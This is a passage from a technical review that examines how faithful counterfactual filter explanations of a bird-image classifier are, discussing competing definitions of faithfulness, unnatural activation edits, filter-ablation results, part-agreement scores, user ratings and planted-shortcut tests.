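| Random, changed at every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. All versions also reduced accuracy on the training images, which suggests that they helped by weakening the system's tendency to give common answers. A simple penalty that used no regions reached 48.9%.

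The equivalent control for Tariq and Zia would shuffle the filter sets among the species, so that the grackle might get the warbler's set. This would keep the set sizes, overlaps and loss weights the same and remove only the match between class and filters. One would repeat the retraining with several random seeds and choose the settings on separate images. If the shuffled sets produced the same gain, the gain would come from regularisation. A second control could use the filters with the largest head weights for each class, to test whether the explainer adds anything to those weights.

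Some methods pass such a test. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) combined several training objectives based on the regions that people marked, and found that random regions did not produce the same improvement. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models fine-tuned with written explanations, had a mixed result. Replacing the explanations with random words still improved performance, but less than the real explanations did.

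*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) also provides evidence against the assumption that filters should specialise more. Leavitt and Morcos added a loss that makes each filter respond more or less evenly to the different classes. More even responses raised ResNet18's test accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by over 2 points, while more selective responses lowered accuracy in every network they tested. They applied this loss throughout the network, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from Tariq and Zia's narrower change, but it shows that a nearly opposite change can produce a larger gain.

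Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a repair has removed a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test images often contain the same misleading patterns as the training images. Suppose 95 of 100 test photographs of warblers show branches. A classifier that relies on branches can get those 95 right and the other 5 wrong. If a repair makes it recognise all 5 but misclassify 6 of the 95, its accuracy falls from 95% to 94% even though the shortcut is gone.

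Delzer and Bender therefore divide the images into groups by class and by whether the misleading feature is present. They compared several repair methods on small datasets with strong misleading patterns, and those based on explanations generally did better. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, an earlier method of Bender's, which adds counterfactual images to the training data. They found that the rarest groups had too few validation images for reliable tuning. For the bird classifier, the important groups would be warblers without branches and blackbirds among branches, but Tariq and Zia don't report accuracy for either.

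## What faithfulness means and whether internal edits secure it

Tariq and colleagues trust the CFE model's explanations mainly because the filters come from inside the classifier, and Khan and colleagues claim that this internal access ensures faithfulness. Whether that claim holds depends on the definition of faithfulness, which researchers don't agree on.

### Competing definitions

Khan and colleagues describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's internal reasoning. This is close to the everyday meaning, but they don't say how to measure it. They criticise several other methods for not evaluating faithfulness properly, although FCVE's FID and proximity scores don't measure it either.

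In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) propose a measurable definition of faithfulness. They distinguish the true distribution of images in the target class, p(x|t), from the distribution the classifier has implicitly learned, p_θ(x|t), where θ stands for its weights. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the true distribution and faithful if it could have come from the learned one. If a classifier has learned an unrealistic distribution for cowbirds, its faithful cowbird counterfactuals should look unrealistic too.

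An ordinary classifier doesn't generate images, so Altmeyer and colleagues have to reconstruct the distribution of images it has learned for a class. They treat the class score before softmax as a measure of how typical an image is of that class. They start with random inputs, repeatedly adjust them to raise this score while adding noise, and use the results as samples from the learned distribution. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real images of the class.

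But a classifier's predictions don't fully determine this distribution. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same function of the image to every class's score wouldn't change any probability. It would change which images score highest, and therefore which counterfactuals count as faithful. The definition works best for joint energy models, which learn what typical images look like as well as how to label them.

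The definition also applies to images, not activations. If it were applied to activations, a red-eye activation of 100 would count as more typical of a cowbird than 2.5, because with a linear head the cowbird score rises without limit as that activation increases. Applying the definition to a filter edit would require an image that matches the edit.

*Looking in the mirror* adopts the wording of Altmeyer and colleagues but adds its own interpretation. A classifier learns to turn images into features and to separate classes with boundaries, so a faithful method should construct counterfactuals that correspond to both. The MI explainer clearly takes the boundaries into account, but its edited vectors may not correspond to anything the convolutional layers would produce.

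*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SCE, adapts three requirements from a 1993 paper on explaining expert systems. Fidelity means the change is plausible in practice and the classifier responds strongly to it. Understandability means only a few interpretable features change. Sufficiency means the explanation gives enough information to act on, which usually requires several different counterfactuals. This sense of sufficiency is unrelated to sufficient sets of filters. The MI explainer falls short on sufficiency because it gives one edit per target class and can never suggest removing a feature.

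These definitions conflict on plausibility. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues include it in fidelity, while Altmeyer and colleagues keep it separate from faithfulness. Altmeyer and colleagues also use "fidelity" in a much weaker sense, to mean agreement with the classifier's predictions, which every valid counterfactual has automatically.

### Valid or plausible but not faithful

An experiment by Altmeyer and colleagues shows why validity isn't enough. They trained a digit classifier to over 90% accuracy and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The search proposed by Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A second method, which looks for confident predictions, returned something like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, searches only images that a separate generative model can generate, and returned a much more convincing 7. The classifier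 gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so validity can't show which best represents what the classifier has learned about sevens.

REVISE produced the most plausible image, but its generative model would help it draw good sevens even for a poor classifier. In tests on California housing data with an ensemble of ordinary networks, REVISE was again more plausible than ECCCo, the method that Altmeyer and colleagues designed to be faithful, but less faithful. Its implausibility was 0.58, compared with 1.94 for ECCCo, and its unfaithfulness was 3.96, compared with 3.69. The difference in unfaithfulness is small, and the measure is biased towards ECCCo, which uses the same class score in its search. With an ensemble of joint energy models, a variant of ECCCo nearly matched REVISE on implausibility (0.60 against 0.59) and had lower unfaithfulness (1.28 against 1.39). An explanation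 can therefore be both plausible and faithful when the classifier has learned the data well.

An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that a poor-quality image that reveals the features a classifier uses is more valuable than a good-quality image that doesn't. Suppose a classifier relies on branches to recognise warblers. A photograph of a blackbird with branches crudely pasted behind it would look fake, but if the branches changed the label to "warbler", the image would expose the classifier's mistake.

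### The argument from internal access

Neither Tariq and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues set out their argument step by step, but it seems to be this:

1. The edit acts on the classifier's own computation, not on a simplified copy of it or on an image drawn by another network.
2. The edit changes the prediction.
3. The edited filters stand for features that the classifier uses.
4. Therefore, the explanation reports why the classifier decided as it did.

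The first premise describes a real advantage over methods such as LIME. LIME fits a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour near one input, so any error in that model can become an error in the explanation. The CFE model runs the classifier's actual head, so it computes the effect of its edits without approximation.

Goyal and colleagues' method shares this advantage with the CFE model. It copies cells between the classifier's own feature maps and needs no generative model, so it satisfies the first premise equally well. Both papers wrongly list it among methods that alter pixels, and Khan and colleagues also incorrectly say that it uses GANs.

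More importantly, the premise holds only from the edited layer onward. In the bird classifier, the edit comes after all 13 convolutional layers. The remaining linear head is the easiest part of the network to understand and contains only 102,600 of its roughly 14.8 million parameters, or 0.7%. The edit doesn't explain how the pixels produced the activations it changes.

Suppose two classifiers have the same head and produce the same g for a photograph of a blackbird, but the "red-eye" filter responds only to eyes in one and to any small red disc, including a berry, in the other. An explainer given this g would return the same filters and amounts for both, although the classifiers rely on different features. A pixel edit would pass through every layer and could reveal the difference. Khan and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat working on pixels as a sign of unfaithfulness. A pixel edit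 tests more of the classifier than a filter edit does, although it doesn't show the intermediate steps.

The second premise is true when an edit succeeds, but it provides little evidence for the conclusion because the MI explainer is trained to produce this result. Edits would succeed even on a classifier that had learned nothing. If the head's weights were random, about 92% of the 200 classes would have the largest weight for at least one of the 512 filters, and raising that filter far enough would produce the class. A search for edits would therefore succeed for nearly every target class, and each edit would accurately describe the classifier's behavior.

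The third premise needs separate evidence, both that the filter represents the named feature and that the classifier uses it for the decision. The names come from images that activate the filter strongly, but a filter can have several meanings. Tariq and colleagues say that their filters are "actively being used in the decision-making process" for an image. They criticise concept activation vectors, which measure how sensitive a model is to a concept, for not establishing this.

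An MI filter may not meet this standard either. If its activation was zero before the edit, it contributed nothing to any score. The filter can help explain why the classifier didn't choose the target class, but it wasn't part of the evidence for the chosen class. The MC filters do take part in the original computation, but the choice of mask can itself determine the predicted class. Effects that the explainer wasn't trained to produce, such as the changed labels of the painted photographs, are better evidence for the third premise than the success of the edits.

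### Activations that no photograph produces

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that a real image could produce the edited activations. The explanation "It would have been a cowbird with a higher red-eye activation" is informative about birds only if some photograph would raise that activation and leave the others nearly unchanged.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily edits violate this assumption. Suppose two activations in photographs of cowbirds always lie within a circle of radius 1 around their average values. One photograph is at the right edge of the circle and another is at the top. If we combine the first activation from the right-edge photograph with the second activation from the top one, the result is 1.41 from the centre, so no cowbird photograph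 has both values, even though each came from a real one. Grant and colleagues prove that copying single activations in this way will eventually produce a point outside the region for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the activation axes. In such a box, each activation's range doesn't depend on the others.

Grant and colleagues also tested three common ways of editing activations in language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a learned part of the activations between two inputs. All three moved the activations away from their natural distribution, even though such methods can produce the intended behaviour with high accuracy. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid. Their measurements don't show how large the effect is in image classifiers, but the geometrical argument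 applies there too.

Whether an unnatural activation matters depends on what one wants to claim. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it does not change the later computation. The head of the bird classifier converts 512 activations into 200 scores, so g can change in at least 312 independent directions without affecting any score. In the toy classifier, raising the red patch by 0.75 and the red eye by 0.5 while lowering the dark body by 1.5 leaves the scores at 8, 3.5 and 2.

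This change is harmless if we care only about the output, but not if we care about individual filters, because the red patch now contributes 7.5 points to the blackbird score instead of 6. Grant and colleagues point out that changes can cancel out in a total and still affect its separate terms. A filter explanation is a claim about those terms, so departures can affect it without affecting the label.

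They call a departure pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or causes changes in behaviour that the test doesn't reveal. Suppose we add a hidden unit to the toy classifier that computes

h = max(0, red patch + red eye − 4.5)

and contributes 10h points to cowbird. If no real photograph has both a strong red patch and a strong red eye, the unit never becomes active. But raising the red eye by 1.2 in the blackbird photograph brings the two activations to a total of 4.7, so h becomes 0.2 and cowbird gains 2 extra points. Cowbird now wins by 9.1 to 8, whereas without the hidden unit it would have lost by 7.1 to 8. The new label seems to confirm that the red eye matters as much as we thought, but it partly comes from a unit that has never affected a real prediction.

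This can't happen in the head of Tariq and colleagues' classifier because that head is linear and has no hidden units. It could happen in the dense layers of the original VGG-16, or after an edit to an earlier convolutional layer. Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over edits to language models that succeed through a dormant pathway, and cites a finding that interaction effects grow as the edited activations move further from the originals. That finding is a reason to prefer small edits in networks with nonlinear heads.

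One can at least check whether an edited vector is unusual. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, measures how far an edited activation vector a lies from normal ones by the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal activations. The measure takes account of which activations occur together. If two activations are each 1.5 standard deviations above average, neither is remarkable. But if they have a correlation of −0.8, meaning that one is usually low when the other is high, D is 4.7.

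By default, the library flags any distance above 2, which would be far too strict for a whole vector g because an ordinary vector with 512 entries has a distance of about 23. One would have to set the threshold using other photographs. The library also labels an unusual edit pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores. Any MI edit that changes the label has a large effect, so this rule would count every successful but unusual edit as pernicious, including those that work for the expected reason. The distance is useful as a warning, but it can't show which pathway produced the result.

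### Adversarial examples inside the network

An MI edit resembles an adversarial perturbation. Both come from searching for a small change that makes the classifier output a chosen label, without requiring the result to resemble the training data. The MI explainer changes g instead of the pixels. An adversarial image is still a valid input to the classifier, but an edited g may not correspond to any image.

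Edits to filter activations are easier to interpret than adversarial changes to pixels, even when they are equally unrealistic. An adversarial perturbation can exploit irregularities in millions of weights across many layers, and people usually can't see any meaning in it. A linear head has no such irregularities, because adding one unit to a filter's activation always changes a given class's score by the same amount. The smallest edit uses the filters with the most favourable weights, and in a well-trained classifier these are probably related to the target class.

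The edited activations must be ones that a natural photograph could produce. Requiring only that some image produce them isn't enough, because adversarial images can produce activations typical of the wrong class. *Looking in the mirror* trains its decoder with a loss that compares the edited vector with the activations of the resulting picture. If the two match, an image with those activations exists, but it could still be adversarial.

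Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that natural-looking images don't always make an explanation faithful, because a classifier's output can vary erratically between similar realistic images. A search for the smallest change may then find a local quirk instead of a feature that the classifier generally uses. To avoid this, SCE trains a smoother copy of the classifier and searches with the copy's gradients, but checks the label with the original. Edits to the filter activations that feed a linear head don't need this smoothing, but only because they skip the convolutional layers where the irregularities arise.

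### Two replies

One could argue that an edit is informative even if no image would cause it. An engineer can learn how a circuit works by applying a voltage it would never receive in normal use. Likewise, raising the red-eye filter to an unrealistic level still correctly shows how strongly the head links that filter to "cowbird". Input-output tests like this are a legitimate way to study a mechanism, and switching filters off often creates unnatural activations too.

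This reply is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Khan and colleagues draw. The test shows how the head responds to an activation, not whether such an activation occurs or why the classifier labelled this photograph "blackbird". If the head is linear, its weights also give the same information without any editing.

The other reply is that pixel-space counterfactuals have a worse problem, since many of them depend on an outside generative model. Altmeyer and colleagues also criticize this dependence because it leaves the generative model, rather than the classifier, to learn what a realistic explanation looks like.

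The CFE model doesn't depend on an outside model, but FCVE partly does because it uses a decoder. Some pixel methods also work without an outside model, including the search by Wachter and colleagues and the basic form of ECCCo, which tries to keep images typical by the classifier's own standards. The reply is therefore a good argument against some rivals, but it doesn't show that filter edits are faithful.

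### Which claims an edit can support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a way to match claims to evidence. Their scheme comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and applies equally well to filters and to the language models they discuss. It distinguishes three levels of question, and evidence at one level doesn't by itself support claims at the next.

| Question | Example for the red-eye filter | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
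|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Is the filter more active on photographs of cowbirds? | Its activation helps predict whether the bird is a cowbird | The classifier uses it to recognise cowbirds |
| Intervention | Does raising the filter make "cowbird" more likely across a set of photographs? | Raising it changes the output under the tested conditions | It is the only mechanism, or works the same way on other kinds of photograph |
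| Counterfactual | Would raising the filter have changed the label of this photograph? | With this edit and everything else fixed, the label would have changed | The same edit would work on other photographs |

Joshi and colleagues also warn that something that can control a model's output isn't necessarily a concept the model represents. In language models, adding a certain direction to the activations can make refusals more likely. That direction is a useful control, but it may combine several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. The same caution applies to an MI filter when raising its activation makes the classifier predict "cowbird".

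Such overstatement may be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged a claim's strength partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure doesn't mean half the findings were wrong.

The view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision seems too pessimistic for edits to a classifier's activations. The classifier is deterministic when in use, so one can rerun it on the same photograph, change one activation and hold everything else fixed. It is therefore easy to verify a claim such as "this photograph would have received the label 'cowbird' if filter 15 had been higher by this amount". The caution does apply to "this bird would have received the label 'cowbird' if its eye had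 been red", because that claim also depends on how a red eye affects every filter.

What one can learn about a model also depends on how one can interact with it. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one of which is magnetised, so telling them apart requires a magnet. Edits to g likewise cannot distinguish the two classifiers whose "red-eye" filters respond to different things. Their heads are identical, so every edit has the same effect on both, and only a new image, such as a photograph of red berries, can reveal the difference.

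## How faithfulness has been tested

To test the CFE model's explanations, Tariq and colleagues switched off the filters that the explanations list and counted how many birds the classifier still recognised, compared the highlighted regions with labelled bird parts, and asked people to rate the explanations. Only the first test measures what the classifier relies on. In stronger tests, researchers build a classifier whose main reason for its decisions they already know, but the published results concern edits to images or to directions in a separate network.

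### Switching off a class's filters

For each of five species, Tariq and colleagues ran the MC explainer on all the test photographs of that species and pooled the filters it selected. They then switched off the whole pool and measured accuracy on all 5,794 test images and class recall, the share of the species' photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. For comparison, they switched off about 40 random filters. Overall accuracy was 69.5% with every filter on.

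| Species | MC filters switched off | Recall, all filters on | Recall, random filters off | Recall, MC filters off | Overall accuracy, MC filters off | Photographs of other species lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 31 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 30.0% | 67.6% | about 90 |
| Bronzed cowbird | 43 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 3.3% | 67.4% | about 100 |
| American redstart | 33 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 66.0% | about 185 |
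| Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow | 44 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 67.7% | about 90 |
| Myrtle warbler | 37 | 53.3% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 67.7% | about 90 |

The last column is not in the paper but is calculated from the other figures, assuming that each species has 30 test photographs, as the blackbird does. It shows a net loss because some photographs may have gained the right label while others lost it.

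Without the 31 filters, the classifier misclassified 19 of the 28 blackbirds it had recognised before. This is the best evidence for the MC filters, because the explainer is trained only to find sets of filters that are sufficient for a prediction, and those filters may not be necessary for it.

Tariq and colleagues conclude that the filters represent features "exclusive to that class", which goes too far. The fall in overall accuracy from 69.5% to 67.6% amounts to about 110 photographs, and only 19 of them show red-winged blackbirds. The filters still matter far more to the blackbird than to the average species, since the classifier lost 68% of its correct labels for blackbirds and about 2% of those for all other species combined. In the redstart's case, the classifier lost about eleven times as many correct labels for other species as for the redstart.

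The average may also hide large losses for a few similar species, like those Zhou and colleagues found for bedrooms and youth hostels. The classifier correctly labels about 20 test photographs of a typical species. Losing 90 correct labels could mean one fewer for about half of the species, or none left for four or five species. Reporting recall for each of the 200 classes would show which.

### A baseline that is easy to beat

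Removing 40 random filters is a mild test for this classifier, because it was trained with dropout to work without many of its filters. Random removal still reduced the number of recognised Myrtle warblers from 16 to 12, though Tariq and colleagues call its effect negligible. Removing the MC filters reduced the number to 2, a loss of 14, which is 10 more than random removal caused. A random draw from all 512 filters would on average include about three of the warbler's own 37, which may explain part of the loss from random removal. The paper gives one random result per class and doesn't say how many draws it represents.

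A fairer baseline would remove the same number of filters, chosen for the largest average contribution to the class's score, g(k) W(k,c), over photographs of the species. With a linear head, removing any other set of that size lowers the class's average score by no more than this. Removing the MC filters could at best match that reduction, though it might still lower recall more, because recall depends on the class's lead over rival species. The explainer's sparsity and logits losses already favour filters with a large value of this product, so the two sets may be nearly the same. If so, the test would support identifying important filters from the activations and weights, and would give no reason to train an explainer. Ghorbani and Zou made a similar comparison between Neuron Shapley and another way of ranking filters.

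Testing on the same photographs that supplied the pool probably exaggerates the fall a little, because every photograph is certain to lose all of its own MC filters. A new photograph of a blackbird might have a few MC filters outside the pool. Pooling masks from training photographs, as Tariq and Zia did for their error detector, would have avoided the problem.

The test also removes the whole pool of 31 filters, so it evaluates the pool rather than any single explanation. The explanation for the main example lists only 13 filters. Checking it would require switching off just those 13 and seeing whether the label changes. In 9 photographs, the classifier still recognised the blackbird with all 31 filters removed, so the pool wasn't necessary for the label there.

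MI filters have had no such test, but one would be easy to design. Researchers could pool the filters whose activations the MI explainer increases to change the prediction for other birds to "Bronzed cowbird", switch them off, and measure recall on real bronzed cowbirds. If these filters detect the features the classifier uses to recognize the species, recall should fall. The result could be compared with the effect of switching off the filters with the largest weights for "Bronzed cowbird", since the smallest edit changes mostly those filters.

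### Why keeping the label proves less

The recall test is more informative than the observation that 13 filters keep the label. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) shows that selecting neurons because they preserve an output can be misleading. It examines methods that prune a network to a small set of neurons that still gives the same response to one input. When the methods kept 10% of the neurons, every set they found included neurons that had been inactive for that input and became active only after pruning.

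This can happen because a neuron may be inactive only while another neuron inhibits it. If pruning removes the inhibiting neuron, the inactive one starts to contribute to the output, although it had no part in the original decision. The paper also gives an algorithm that deliberately searches for such irrelevant neurons and still reproduces the network's response.

MC filters in the last convolutional layer can't fail in this way. The mask multiplies each activation, so a filter at zero stays at zero. Tariq and colleagues say the method can also be applied to earlier layers, where this failure would be possible. A mask there could activate filters in later layers, and the classifier might then keep its label because of those filters.

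### Agreement with labelled parts of birds

Tariq and colleagues also compared their highlighted regions with a list of the parts that distinguish two species. They took this test from *SCOUT* (2020), a method that produces a heat map of the regions that suggest the predicted class but not a chosen other class. The CUB dataset marks 15 points on each bird, such as the beak, the crown and the left wing, and records attributes for each part. For part k and species a and b, *SCOUT* measures the difference by

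exp[KL(φ_a ‖ φ_b) + KL(φ_b ‖ φ_a)]

where φ_a and φ_b are the distributions of the part's attributes in the two species, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 1 if the distributions are identical. If 90% of one species and 10% of the other have red eyes, and all the rest have brown eyes, it is about 34. The 80% of part-and-pair combinations with the largest values count as real differences.

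Recall here means the share of the distinguishing parts that lie inside the highlighted region, and precision is the share of the marked parts inside the region that are distinguishing. The test simulates users with two levels of knowledge. For a "beginner" the other class is chosen at random, and for an "advanced" user it is the classifier's second choice. Tariq and colleagues used photographs from five classes and compared the MC filters with SCOUT and Grad-CAM.

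| Method | Recall, beginner | Precision, beginner | Recall, advanced | Precision, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| SCOUT | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| MC filters | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The MC filters did better than SCOUT on all four measures. They had higher recall than Grad-CAM but no better precision. All the recall values are low. If about 12 of the 15 parts distinguish two random species, a recall of 0.05 means the region contained fewer than one of those 12 on average.

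The precision values for beginners are no better than chance. If 80% of the combinations count as real differences, a region that covered parts at random would have an expected precision of about 0.80, and none of the methods exceeded that. (This assumes that Tariq and colleagues kept the 80% threshold.)

The results for advanced users are more encouraging. The MC explainer doesn't receive the second class, so it should highlight the same region in both settings, and only the list of distinguishing parts should change. Precision roughly halved while recall doubled, which implies that the lists were about a quarter as long, or around 3 parts. Random regions would then have a precision of about 0.2, half that of the MC filters and Grad-CAM. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but it suggests that both methods tend to highlight parts that separate similar species.

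Tariq and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's high precision to its larger highlighted area, which includes more parts. But precision is the share of highlighted parts that are distinguishing, so including more parts raises it only if enough of them are distinguishing. A larger area should increase recall instead, yet Grad-CAM's recall was lower than their method's.

They also doubt the list of distinguishing parts. For the red-winged blackbird and the bronzed cowbird, it includes only the eyes, not the colour and pattern of the wings, so an explanation that highlights the blackbird's red wing spot, as theirs does, would count as wrong. They report the same problem for a few other classes and call for more robust measures.

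Even a perfect list of how the birds differ wouldn't measure faithfulness, because the classifier may use something else to tell them apart. If it recognises warblers by the branches behind them, a faithful explanation would highlight the branches and none of the 15 parts, and would score worse than an explanation that wrongly highlighted the wings.

### Heat maps as rivals

The comparison with Grad-CAM used its default form, which has no second class. *Grad-CAM* (2016) also describes a counterfactual form. The default form weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. The counterfactual form reverses the sign of the gradients:

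α(k,c) = (1/Z) Σ_ij (−∂y_c / ∂A_ij(k))

Here A_ij(k) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), Z is the number of positions, and y_c is the score of class c. The resulting map highlights regions whose removal would increase the network's confidence in c.

With average pooling and a linear head, the gradient for every position in map k is W(k,c) / Z. Default Grad-CAM therefore sums the feature maps using the head's own weights, and the counterfactual form highlights filters with negative weights for c. The toy classifier has no negative weights, so the counterfactual map for cowbird would be blank. A better baseline would use the difference between the two class scores. For "blackbird rather than cowbird", the red patch would get a weight of 2, the red eye −3, and the dark body and branches 0. The map would highlight the red patch but not the dark body, as a contrastive explanation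 should, and it would need no second network.

Tariq and colleagues also compared the three methods by eye on a photograph of a bronzed cowbird. Grad-CAM highlighted the head, neck and belly for "Bronzed cowbird" and only the head for "Red-winged blackbird", while SCOUT highlighted features that the two birds share. The MI filters identified a red spot on the wing as the missing feature. Tariq and colleagues point out that the heat maps cannot show this spot because they only mark regions of the photograph itself, which doesn't contain it. The CFE model avoids this limit by displaying its filters on photographs of the other species. Goyal and colleagues' method can also show a missing feature, because it copies regions from a second photograph.

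In their other comparison, Tariq and colleagues give SCOUT too little credit. The classifier mistook the blackbird with an orange wing spot for a Myrtle warbler, and SCOUT highlighted the spot as the region that separates the warbler from the blackbird. They reject this explanation because the spot is a feature of the true class. But when they painted the spot red, the label changed to "Red-winged blackbird", so the spot's colour affected the decision. SCOUT therefore highlighted the right region, although it didn't indicate that the spot should be red.

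### What users thought of the explanations

For the user study, Tariq and colleagues recruited 30 people with little knowledge of computer vision and 10 who regularly train image classifiers. Participants first saw a photograph, the classifier's label, pictures of the predicted species and another likely species, and instructions for reading each kind of explanation. They then saw the classifier's decisions on 10 test images, with explanations from all three methods, and rated the methods.

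| Method and group | Understandability | Usefulness | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, non-experts | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SCOUT, non-experts | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| CFE model, non-experts | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM, experts | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| SCOUT, experts | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| CFE model, experts | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The paper describes a scale from 0 to 4, on which an average of 4.5 is impossible. The non-experts' average confidence score of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.9 is also impossible on that scale, because everyone would have to give the top score and the standard deviation would be 0. The scale probably ran from 1 to 5.

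Both groups preferred the CFE model. Among non-experts it led Grad-CAM by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, with standard deviations of about 1, and the paper reports no significance test. Among experts it led by 0.7 to 0.8 points, but there were only 10 of them. Tariq and colleagues suggest that the experts found filters easy to understand because they already knew how such networks work.

A user may be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the classifier. Participants in the study didn't have to predict its label for a new photograph, spot its mistakes, or guess the effect of changing the bird's eye. They also couldn't compare the explanations with what the classifier did, so a convincing but false explanation could have received the same ratings. Goyal and colleagues at least measured whether their explanations helped students label birds, although that tests knowledge of birds more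 than knowledge of the classifier. Bender, Kunz and colleagues cite user studies in which heat maps were no more helpful than the most similar training images for judging a model's decisions.

### Planting a shortcut

The tests so far lack a known right answer. Researchers can supply one by adding a misleading feature to the training images of one class, so that the classifier learns to rely on it. They then check whether an explanation reveals the feature. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues used three such classification tasks:

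- Smiling faces, where a mark like a copyright tag in the bottom right corner usually indicates the answer.
- Squares of different brightness, where the brightness of the background follows that of the square. The background covers more pixels, and the classifier learns to use it instead of the square.
- Tissue samples from the Camelyon17 dataset, where all malignant samples come from one hospital and all benign ones from another.

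One study compared SCE with three other methods that redraw images (ACE, DiME and FastDiME) by their flip rate, non-adversarial rate and dominant rate. The flip rate is the share of attempts that change the classifier's label. The non-adversarial rate is the share of those changes that also change the label given by a second classifier, trained from a different random start to imitate the first. The dominant rate is how often the new image changes the feature that dominates the classifier's decisions, divided by how often that feature actually dominates, so the ideal is 100%.

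The last measure, gain, indicates whether the explanations help repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the right answers inspects the counterfactuals and proposes corrections to the training data, and the classifier is retrained. Gain is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removes on test images without the misleading correlation. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% halves the errors, so the gain is 50%. The table gives the results for the squares.

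| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
| SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |

DiME changed almost a third of the labels but had a dominant rate of zero, so its successful edits missed the background on which the classifier relied. Someone who saw only the flip rate would think DiME had explained those decisions. There was a similar gap on the faces with the tag, where DiME changed 88.5% of the labels but only 12.4% of these changes also worked on the copy. SCE changed 94.0% of the labels on these faces, and 100.0% of its changes also worked on the copy.

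Tariq and colleagues report no test with a planted shortcut for the CFE model, and neither do the papers on FCVE and on debugging. Such a test would be especially informative for filters because a linear head provides an exact answer for each one. One could add a small coloured tag to every training photograph of warblers, train the classifier, and paste the tag into new photographs of blackbirds. If the tag changes filter k's activation by Δg(k), the warbler gains on the blackbird by

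Σ_k [W(k, warbler) − W(k, blackbird)] Δg(k)

Each term is the part of the tag's effect that passes through one filter. The filters with the largest terms should be prominent among the MC filters for tagged photographs that the classifier labels "warbler". They should also appear among the MI filters that turn an untagged blackbird into a warbler. As a control, one would train a second classifier on photographs in which the tag is equally common for all species. Some of its filters might still respond to the tag, but a good explanation shouldn't list them as reasons for "warbler".

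### The nearest test of an internal edit

The closest published test is the October 2026 work by Bender, Kunz and colleagues on visual foundation models (large networks trained for general use). It edits directions in CLIP rather than filters in the classifier under study. Its ranking still put the planted water jet first among the clues that separated fireboats from lifeboats.

The researchers then retrained the classifier to ignore the water jet and the other clues a person had marked as misleading. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. This is good evidence for the explanation because the improvement came mostly where relying on water jets would have caused mistakes.

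However, the test was easier than it would be in practice. Bender, Kunz and colleagues planted the shortcut by using a dictionary direction to select training images, and the ranking later had to find that same direction, so the dictionary was certain to contain it. A real shortcut might correspond to no single direction, or to several at once. A list of filters would have the same problem.

Their attempts to remove shortcuts point to this problem. They set the component of the frozen network's representation along the misleading direction to zero, then retrained a linear classifier on the result. The gain on the squares was 53.4%, compared with 84.7% from retraining with counterfactual images. On photographs of blond and dark-haired people, in which hair colour and gender were correlated, the gains were 22.6% and 70.6%. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a large network can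 represent the same concept along several directions.

P-ClArC, which Delzer and Bender include in their comparison of repair methods, also projects out the direction of an unwanted feature. According to Bender, Kunz and colleagues, it had a gain of 56.2% on the squares but made the classifier slightly worse (−5.0%) on photographs of crocodiles and lizards, where the misleading feature was the whole background. Switching off the filters in an explanation could fail for the same reason, even if they are all relevant. A shortcut test should therefore check both whether the list contains some of the right filters and how much of the tag's effect remains when the listed filters are off.

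### Random weights and retrained copies

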